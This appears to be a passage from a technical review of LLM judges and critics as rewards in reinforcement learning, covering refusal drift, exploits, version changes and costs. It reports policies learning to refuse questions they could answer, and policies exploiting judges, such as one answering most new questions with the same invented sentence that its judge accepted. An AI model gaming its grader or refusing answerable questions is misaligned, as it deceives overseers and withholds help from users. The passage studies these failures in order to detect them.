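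A higher reward for "I don't know" could teach a policy to abstain without a strict cut. GRPO cancels much of this change, because the advantages in a group with only two different rewards don't depend on the gap between them. Yue and Vance therefore turned off the division by the standard deviation, raised the reward for abstaining to 0.85 and left the judge's cut at 0.5. Llama then refused only 1% of the questions about former-state capitals, so it didn't lose that category. But the judge still rewarded wrong answers, and Llama gave 26 of them per 100 questions, compared with 16 under the answer key with the same reward for abstaining.

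### Changing twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and removed the judge from the run. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals that the policy already knew.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals refused, Llama | New former-state capitals refused, Qwen |
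|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure above is an average of two runs. A repeat of the test for Llama used a more lenient cut, where the grader accepts as many answers as the answer key does. The two graders differed on only 12 of 750 questions. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected all twelve, and all three runs in one condition were far from all three in the other. This is strong evidence that the difference in grading caused the rise in refusals.

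The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than the judge that trained it. A judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A policy can recognise whether a new question is about a former state, but it can't run the judge on that question.

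Yue and Vance compared policies trained with the judges to policies trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random. At the same overall abstention rate, for every 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, and the others refused 26.6. The judges had mostly changed which questions the policy refused, which neither accuracy nor the abstention rate measures.

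The loss extended beyond capitals. In a set of 2,569 new questions, Llama refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that it had answered reliably before training. It refused 42% when trained with random rejections of similar strictness, and 3% when trained with the answer key.

### A jury of five judges

Yue and Vance also trained policies on the majority vote of five judges from different developers to see whether several judges would do better than one. They set the cutoffs so that the jury was as strict as a single judge. The Llama policy still refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals, and the Qwen policy refused 85%. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. On the question set that included these capitals, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

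The jury was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an engineer could use a looser cutoff without accepting more wrong answers. At one such cutoff, the jury would have rejected two of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges rejected between four and eight. Yue and Vance didn't train with this looser jury. In the experiment with hand-set verdicts, four rejections were enough for Llama to refuse 85% of the capitals, so training with the looser jury might not have prevented Llama from refusing them.

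### Why knowledge of single answers stayed behind

Yue and Vance found that policies learned very little about new questions from a grader that had the right answers, even though twelve wrong verdicts can change a policy so much. They compared each trained policy with a simple rule for the untrained one, which was to sample 32 answers, give the most common one, and abstain on the questions where the samples agreed least. The rule abstained exactly as often as the trained policy did.

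On the 100-point scale of true reward, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge had the reference answer scored 1.0 above. The intervals for both judges include zero. Yue and Vance followed individual questions and found that the graders' knowledge accounted for about one extra corrected answer per hundred.

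This is less surprising because rewarding "Vienna" as the capital of Austria-Hungary makes that answer more likely for that question, but provides no information about the capital of Yugoslavia. On a new question, the policy has no access to the grader. It can use its own confidence, which GRPO has trained it to act on, and any pattern it can recognise in the question or in the form of its answer.

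Yue and Vance measured how far grading errors carried over to new questions by dividing their effect on those questions by their effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for a grader that rewarded wrong answers according to an arbitrary code, with no pattern to learn, and 0.09 for the wrong answers that one judge accepted. It was 0.67 for a grader that rewarded long answers, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for one that mostly rejected right answers to certain types of question. This helps explain why the exploits in the previous section spread so well, since a fluent solution with a wrong step is a form of answer that works on almost any problem.

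All these results come from short factual questions. Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to harmless and harmful requests, but they couldn't test for the effect there because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories. The effect was weaker in smaller policies.

### The policy's own vote as the reward

Because so little of the grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 matched, they used that answer as the key. If fewer matched, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method uses no judge and no labels during training.

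The vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key in true reward (95% interval −1.1 to 0.7), averaged over two policies and three sets of questions. Llama refused to name 11% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen refused 9%, far fewer than after training with a strict judge. The vote can still be wrong about a single capital, but it doesn't introduce another model's errors about a whole category.

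The vote works only if agreement is a good sign that an answer is right. On one set of trivia questions, it rewarded Qwen's answers that had 20 to 25 matching samples, though only 47% of them were right. The policy learned to answer nearly everything and finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 fixed this, but an engineer would need labelled questions to know that 20 was too low. More knowledgeable graders also did somewhat better. On average, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader earned 2.0 points more than the vote, and using the judge with reference answers earned 3.1 more.

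### When a measured accuracy goes out of date

In these runs, training mainly changed which questions the policy answered, and changed its answers much less. The KL penalty kept 94.5% of its correct answers on new questions the same as before training, so error rates measured on the untrained policy's answers remained fairly relevant. Many other runs change the answers much more.

A critic's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers in a sample. Suppose those answers fall into kinds, with $w_k$ the share of kind $k$ and $a_k$ the probability that the critic accepts it. Then

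$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Freezing the critic fixes every $a_k$, but training still changes the share of each kind of answer. Suppose the critic accepts 10% of ordinary mistakes and 90% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is then 10.8%. If the rare kind grows to half of the wrong answers, the rate rises to 50%, even though the critic would still give every old answer the same score. The true-positive rate can also fall if the policy starts writing correct answers in a form that the critic tends to reject.

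*Weblica* (2026) gives a typical example of such a figure. It describes agents that learn to use websites, with GPT-4o judging whether each attempt succeeded, and reports that the judge agreed with people 88% of the time. That figure holds for attempts like the ones people graded. If an agent has since learned to stop on pages that only look finished, the judge's agreement with people would need to be measured again.

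Yue and Vance also trained some policies without the KL penalty, and between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with the penalty. In one of these runs, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. In two others, they trained Llama with a lenient judge, and Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. Error rates measured on the untrained policy's answers would have given little warning of either result.

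### What periodic gold checks can catch

The remedy is to repeat the measurement at intervals on a fresh sample of the policy's answers, with gold verdicts from people or a trusted rule. A sample of 200 answers has an 87% chance of including an exploit that appears in 1% of answers, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 0.1%. The check will therefore probably catch an exploit only after it has begun to spread, though that may still be early enough to stop the run.

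A random sample is much worse at revealing that the policy now declines most questions of one kind. If new questions had the same mix as the training set that included the capitals, a sample of 200 would contain four or five about the capitals of former states. The policy would mostly reply "I don't know", which a gold check counts as neither right nor wrong. To find the loss, the engineer has to keep a list of questions that the starting policy answered correctly, ask them again, and count refusals by kind of question.

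Yue and Vance also recommend running the judge, before training, on the answers that the untrained policy gives most consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. This count predicted fairly well which kinds Llama would refuse after training at the strictest cut (rank correlation 0.65), but not at the lenient one (0.14), where there were few refusals to rank. The kinds of question also have to be narrow enough. Judges rejected only 18% of the consistent right answers about capitals in general, the lowest rate of the ten kinds tested, because most of those questions were about familiar present-day countries.

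### When a hosted judge changes version

A judge hosted by another company can change even if its user changes nothing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in hosted models that grade essays. It used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of scores that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

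| Change of version | Change in agreement, 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama | −0.013 to 0.030 |

None of the five passed a test for being equivalent to the version before it. One Sonnet update improved agreement and the next reduced it by more, so a newer version isn't reliably a better judge. The study compared hosted services, so it can't separate changes in a model's weights from changes in the software around it. During the study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers noticed within hours because they were regularly sending the same test prompts, with random sampling turned off, and comparing the replies.

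How much an update to the judge matters depends on how the run uses the scores. If the new version marks every answer one point lower, GRPO's advantages don't change. But if the run accepts only answers that score above a fixed cutoff, the same shift can greatly reduce how many pass. In Yue and Vance's experiment, raising the cutoff from 0.940 to 0.982 reduced the share of Llama's answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 37%. An update that lowered the judge's highest probabilities by 0.04 would have a similar effect.

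A change in ranking affects GRPO directly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges to rank language models on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and about 5 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places between the two rankings. Fixing the judge's version prevents this kind of change but leaves some noise. When the same comparisons were repeated, 5.16% of Sonnet 4.5's verdicts changed, as did 3.57% of Sonnet 4.6's.

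Some judges vary much more from call to call. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) scored the same 48 texts three times with each judge and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. For repeated calls to the same version, $\tau$ ranged from 0.37 for an older Mistral model to 0.92 for a hosted one. Ignoring ties, about 31% of pairs changed order for the Mistral model and 4% for the hosted one. Between the old and new versions of the hosted judge, $\tau$ was 0.80, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated calls to each, so the update probably changed the ranking more than chance variation would. With the Mistral judge, a single call per text could easily hide such a change or falsely suggest one.

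Variation is most likely to matter for scores near the cut. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a judge called Jev five times on the same answers. On one set, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, always where the average probability was within 0.1 of the cut at 0.5. With a cut at 0.98, the unstable verdicts would probably be those near 0.98, including those on many right answers. The researchers called Jev by a name that always points to the latest version and didn't record the version number in their main runs. A separate test on the same day returned only one version, which makes a version change during the main runs unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

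An engineer can tell a changed judge from a changed policy by keeping a fixed set of old answers and rescoring it at regular intervals. If the scores change by more than they normally vary between repeated calls, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while error rates on new answers rise, the policy has changed. The engineer has to measure the normal variation first, because at the rates found for the two Sonnet versions, 7 to 10 verdicts in a set of 200 would change without any update. Running a downloaded model with open weights avoids updates and retirement.

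### A value function has to follow the policy

A value function estimates the chance that the current policy will succeed from a given point, so it needs to change as the policy improves. The same half-finished solution might lead to success 30% of the time early in training and 80% later. A judge evaluates whether a finished answer is right, and the correct verdict doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

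Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained a language model as a value function alongside a policy that solved mathematics problems. It reads a partial solution, writes out some reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get an estimate $\hat v$. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward. The value function is itself trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward

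$$R_v = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the policy's final answer turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 0.7 earns 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure. The average reward is highest when the estimate equals the policy's true chance of success, so the value function keeps adjusting as that chance changes.

General ability did not make up for the lack of this training. Even with the information about the policy, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 when prompted for estimates, compared with 0.051 for a trained model with eight billion parameters. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.36 and 0.23 in the estimated chance of success.

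An outdated value function does less harm than a wrong critic. In these runs, the advantage before rescaling is simply $r - \hat v$. Subtracting an estimate that depends only on the state $s$ and not on the next action $a$ doesn't change the average update, because

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat v(s) = \hat v(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

Using an outdated estimate of the chance of success as the baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change the expected gradient. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting the same baseline from every reward has no effect on average. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success has risen to 0.8 and the estimate is still 0.3, the average squared advantage is 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an up-to-date estimate.

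The policy trained this way averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with a conventional value function averaged 50.9%, and the best of these reached 51.2%. Three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. Shan and colleagues report only one run of their own method, so its lead over the conventional value function could be chance. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO. The method also adds two preparatory training stages, a rule for dividing answers into segments, and a limit on how much reasoning the value function generates.

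However, the reasoning value function was easier to train than the conventional one. Shan and colleagues tried five learning rates and two training lengths for the conventional version at each model size, and its results still varied widely between seeds. The reasoning version had lower error at every size with a single learning rate and training length. This supports the idea that a pretrained model can reduce tuning, although the team didn't test how many other settings would have worked.

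### Retraining the critic as well

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained web agents in phases, and much of the system changed along with the policy. It based new tasks on ones the agent had failed. The value function was trained on each phase's attempts and helped to choose new tasks by keeping those with an estimated value between 0.05 and 0.75. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its version from the previous phase. A language model trained to judge whether an attempt had succeeded gave a reward of 1 if "YES" was more probable than "NO". The success rate of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.8% to 42.4%.

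The judge in such a system could also learn from the policy's recent attempts. This would help if those attempts had moved away from the judge's training examples. In the NetHack experiment, a reward network fitted once to old comparisons failed, while one that kept receiving fresh comparisons worked. But retraining the judge changes the goal. WebRL stores successful attempts for use in later phases, and if the judge changed between phases, some of them might no longer count as successes. They would need rescoring, as RL-VLM-F does with its stored transitions. Rewards from different phases would also no longer be comparable.

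Retraining also requires a schedule, a mix of old and new examples, and the usual training settings for a fine-tuned critic. Retraining the critic only between phases limits the disruption, because the policy has a stable target during each phase and the engineer can compare the old and new critics on the same answers before switching.

The new labels have to come from a better source than the critic, or retraining will reinforce the critic's existing errors. The policy's recent answers are also an incomplete source of examples. After training with the strictest judge, Llama refused 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously been able to answer, so its latest answers would include almost no examples for correcting the judge on that subject. Those examples would have to come from the answers it gave before training.

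## What does it cost to run a foundation-model critic?

Running a foundation-model critic can cost anywhere from almost nothing to several times as much as the rest of the training run, depending mainly on how many judgements the run needs and how long each one takes. Someone also has to check the judgements, which on a small project can cost more than producing them.

### Two example budgets

The total cost is

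$$C = N c + M h$$

where $N$ is the number of judgements, $c$ is the time or price of one judgement, $M$ is the number of answers or episodes that people check, and $h$ is the cost of each check. The two budgets below are illustrations, and they cover only the judging.

The first is a control task of 10 million frames, as long as the kneeling run. Zhang and colleagues timed two kinds of critic on a single GPU. One took about 2 seconds per frame to caption the frame with a three-billion-parameter vision-language model and compare the caption with the goal using a program. The other took about 5 milliseconds per frame to compare CLIP's embeddings of the frame and the goal directly. Judging all 10 million frames one at a time would take about 231 days with captions and 14 hours with embeddings.

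Even the faster critic can need more hardware than the policy. Rocamonde and colleagues used one GPU for the learning updates and four for rendering the pictures and running CLIP. The rendering counts as part of the critic's computation because the policy didn't need pictures. The 14-hour figure is probably too low for kneeling, which required a much larger CLIP model than the one Zhang and colleagues timed.

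The second budget is for a language model trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers to each, which requires 76,800 verdicts. Suppose each verdict uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, priced at 2 dollars and 10 dollars per million respectively. The input then costs about 307 dollars and the output 384, for a total of about 690 dollars, or just under a cent per verdict.

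These are round prices, not a particular provider's, but a real bill gives a similar figure. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports paying about 2.43 dollars for GPT-4o to label 500 responses, or about half a cent each. At that rate, 76,800 answers would cost about 370 dollars.

The judging format can change the cost much more than this. A judge might write a longer explanation, compare every pair of answers in a group, or give a separate verdict on each rubric item. The rubrics in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) have 11.5 items on average. The table applies the example prices to each format and assumes the same number of tokens per verdict, except for the longer explanation.

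| Format | Verdicts | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 76,800 | 690 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of output | 76,800 | 1,080 |
| Every pair in each group of eight | 268,800 | 2,420 |
| One verdict per rubric item | 883,200 | 7,950 |

### The critic's share of training time

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer health questions, with Qwen3-32B judging every answer against each rubric item. A training step had 64 prompts with 8 answers each, so the judge gave 5,888 verdicts. It took 40 seconds to generate the answers, 60 seconds to judge them, and 15 seconds to update the policy. Judging therefore took slightly more than half of the 115-second step.

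The paper calls this roughly a twofold increase in training cost, which is right for elapsed time. But the judge also used a second machine. If that machine had eight GPUs, like the first, and the team reserved both throughout, each step used 1,840 GPU-seconds, compared with 440 for the policy alone. GPU time would then have risen more than fourfold.

Judging took a smaller share of the time in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which trains a small model to suggest approaches to a larger, frozen model. To score the suggestions for one problem, the frozen model writes 1,024 answers and a judge grades them all. Judging took about 85 seconds of a 413-second step, writing the answers took 300, and updating the small model took 10.

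*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports step times with and without an extra stage in which a model does the scoring. With a larger policy, this stage took up a smaller share of the step, because scoring time less than doubled while the rest of the step took about four times as long.

| Run | Whole step | Critic's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers, judged by rubric | 115 s | 60 s | 52% |
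| Small model suggesting approaches | 413 s | 85 s | 21% |
| Extra scoring stage, 7B policy | 289 s | 133 s | 46% |
| Extra scoring stage, 32B policy | 874 s | 219 s | 25% |

Judging video takes a lot of compute because the critic has to process many frames, and some critics also write long explanations or go back for more frames. In the four set-ups that *StageBreaker* (2026) timed, reward evaluation and policy training together took 63% to 75% of the time in each step.

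### Judging while the policy works

A training system can save time by judging finished answers while the policy is still writing others. The length of a step then depends on whichever takes longer:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{write}}, T_{\text{judge}}) + T_{\text{update}}$$

For the health questions, this gives $\max(40, 60) + 15 = 75$ seconds, down from 115. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, overlapping the work reduced the added time from 133 to 40 seconds for the smaller policy and from 219 to 111 for the larger one.

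Overlapping shortens the run, but the critic still does the same amount of computation, and its GPUs may sit idle much of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, such as 25%, for the judge. A GPU reserved for a seven-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its processing capacity on average. RollPacker therefore runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs.

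Because judges can work in parallel, a large saving in total judging time may shorten a training run by much less. Xie and colleagues compared two judges whose calls took a total of 24.98 and 2.33 hours. Training took 11 hours 12 minutes with the first judge and 8 hours 52 minutes with the second, so saving more than 22 hours of judging shortened the run by 2 hours 20 minutes.

### Labelling a small part of the experience

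A game simulator can produce observations much faster than a language model can judge them. ONI, the NetHack system by Zheng and colleagues, plays 480 copies of the game at once and collects about 32,000 observations a second when no critic is running. Its critic, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, runs on a separate machine and labels the game's messages while the agent keeps playing. The model labels the newest messages first.

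The system kept 80% to 95% of its original speed while Llama labelled messages. It collected about 30,000 observations a second when it only stored the labels, and 26,000 when it also trained a network on them. Over 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, Llama labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of the observations. Labelling every observation at that rate would have taken more than five years.

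Most observations therefore depend on stored labels or on the small network, and an important message may go unlabelled for a long time. This did little harm in NetHack, where the same messages often repeat. Using four GPUs for labelling instead of one produced many more labels, but the agents didn't play significantly better. In a game with more varied messages, the extra labels might have helped.

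Motif, by Klissarov and colleagues, does all the labelling before training and then uses a small network as the reward. It labels 500,000 pairs, which is few compared with the frames used in training, since the policy gets through 500,000 frames in about 25 seconds. The team also trained several policies on the same labels, which reduces the labelling needed per policy. However, Zheng and colleagues say the labelling can take several days of GPU time, and it can't begin until another agent has played a billion steps to supply the messages. Changing a sentence in the prompt means labelling all the pairs again.

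### Judging less often

A critic can also skip most frames. The table applies this to the 10-million-frame example, assuming episodes of 100 frames.

| Frames judged | Judgements | At 2 seconds | At 5 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 10,000,000 | 231 days | 14 hours |
| Every 25th frame | 400,000 | 9.3 days | 33 minutes |
| Last frame of each episode | 100,000 | 2.3 days | 8 minutes |

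Zhang and colleagues say captioning critics have to be called rarely, for example every 25 to 50 steps. By default, they used the CLIP reward every 25 steps, although it is fast enough to run on every frame. The final reward was slightly lower with an interval of 50 steps.

Judging only the end of an episode saves the most, but an untrained policy may then never earn a reward, as discussed earlier. The last frame can also be misleading if the task is to hold a pose, such as kneeling, because the robot could reach the pose just before the episode ends.

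The same choice arises when a language model acts in several steps, such as using a series of tools. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that a typical run of 500 training steps needs about 770,000 judgements if every action gets a reward. At half a second per judgement, a language-model judge would need about 107 GPU-hours, plus any provider fees. Judging only the end of each attempt, with 256 attempts per training step, would take 128,000 judgements and about 18 GPU-hours.

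### Cheaper judgements

A critic that doesn't write text is usually much faster. Zhang and colleagues compared captions and embeddings on 18 pairs of frames from robot tasks, where the second frame showed more progress. The best captioning methods recognised the progress in 12 pairs. CLIP was about as accurate, recognising it in 13, and was 400 times faster. Embeddings capture fine detail poorly, however. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the peg is only about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP receives.

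Embeddings can still be too slow for a fast simulator. When Zheng and colleagues tried a standard sentence-embedding model in NetHack, the system slowed from 28,000 to 1,400 observations a second, even though it stored embeddings for reuse. They switched to a much simpler embedding that ignores word order. It was fast and worked well on the standard tasks, but it couldn't distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from "kill monsters but do not collect gold". Agents trained with it for these opposite goals behaved almost identically, whereas agents trained with Llama's labels pursued different goals.

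A probe is another way to avoid generating text. Xie and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on an answer and a rubric item, then took the model's internal activations at the last token. The probe, a small linear classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels for 500 responses, turned these activations into a probability that the answer met the item. In their timing comparison, this method was faster than using Qwen3-8B, which generated its verdicts as text.

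The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for the one trained with Qwen3-8B and 0.232 before training. But GPT-4o produced both these scores and the probe's training labels, which may favour the probe. In a blind comparison, members of the team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions. They didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained with Qwen3-8B.

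A larger probe did not produce a better policy. The probe built on the eight-billion-parameter model agreed more closely with GPT-4o on test answers, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, so GRPO had little difference between answers to learn from. Probes also need labels that suit the task. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels.

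Switching to a cheaper judge can also reduce quality more than it first appears to. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* tested five judges against human experts on 940 rubric items, measuring agreement by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa with experts | Trained policy's health score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
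| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.80 | 56.6 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only part of its network for each token, and it cut the judging time from 60 to 18 seconds a step. With overlapping, judging would then add no time to a step. The policy trained with this faster judge improved almost a quarter less from its starting score of 23.4, though the paper calls the loss slight. The judge's agreement with experts didn't predict this loss, since gpt-oss-120b had the same kappa and trained one of the best policies. Small judges can also be easier to exploit, which a short test may not reveal.

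Spending more time on judging sometimes improves the policy. In *RRC* (2026), a method that made more comparisons between answers increased training time by 26%, from 10.5 to 13.2 hours, and raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 35.8% to 38.7%.

### The price of human labels

GPT-4o's 500 labelled responses contained 3,766 verdicts on rubric items. If we assume a person needs 30 seconds for each verdict and earns 20 dollars an hour, the same work would take about 31 hours and cost about 630 dollars, some 260 times what Xie and colleagues paid. Even a person who worked ten times faster would cost about 26 times what they paid.

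Over a whole run, the cost gap between human graders and the judge is smaller than it looks, because people don't need to grade every answer. Grading all 76,800 answers by hand, at a minute each, would take 1,280 hours and cost about $25,600, compared with about $690 for the judge. A project would instead pay people to label a few thousand answers and train a reward model on them. That might cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars, which many projects can afford. It would still be slower than using the judge, and a new task would need new labels.

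### Costs that a price list leaves out

Expert time can be the largest item in the budget. If an expert takes five minutes to grade an answer and earns 50 dollars an hour, checking 200 answers costs about 830 dollars, more than all the verdicts in the second example cost. Three such checks during a run would cost 2,500 dollars. Tasks with an answer key avoid most of this expense, but a judge is also less necessary for them.

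A policy that exploits its critic can waste the entire run, including the time spent generating answers and updating the policy. If this happened to one run in three, and retries failed at the same rate, getting a good policy would take 1.5 attempts on average. But a retry with the same critic may well fail in the same way, so the engineer would probably have to change the critic, the prompt or the penalty, and then repeat the checks.

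A hosted judge also makes a project depend on its provider, which can raise the price, limit the number of calls or retire the model. Xie and colleagues point out that results become harder to reproduce exactly, because doing so requires access to one fixed version of the model. Running an open model avoids this and may be cheaper. At PAIR's estimate of half a second per judgement, 76,800 judgements would take about 11 GPU-hours, or 32 dollars if a GPU costs 3 dollars an hour. That assumes the GPUs are used only for judging, and a larger judge would take longer. Someone also has to set up and maintain the server.

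### Is the saved tuning worth it?

Suppose a critic makes each run $m$ times as expensive, and that a good policy takes $a$ runs with the critic or $b$ runs with a hand-written reward. Leaving out the cost of checks and of people's time, the critic is cheaper if

$$a\,m < b$$

Trying every combination of weights for the three-term kneeling reward in the earlier example needed 25 runs. If a critic makes each run use 4.2 times as much GPU time, as the health judge may have done, it still uses less in total as long as it works within five runs. If a good engineer could find suitable weights in four runs, the critic would use more GPU time even if it worked the first time. A fast probe or a small embedding model adds much less to each run, so it would be worth using even if it saved only one or two runs.

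The count of training runs with the critic has to include any used to choose its camera angle, prompt or weight. Some of that work needs no policy training but still costs money. For example, the automated search for wording described earlier could need about 300,000 verdicts, almost four times as many as the whole language-model run in the second example.

If a simple rule can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, there are no reward weights to tune. A critic is then worth its cost only if it accepts enough correct answers that the rule would reject.
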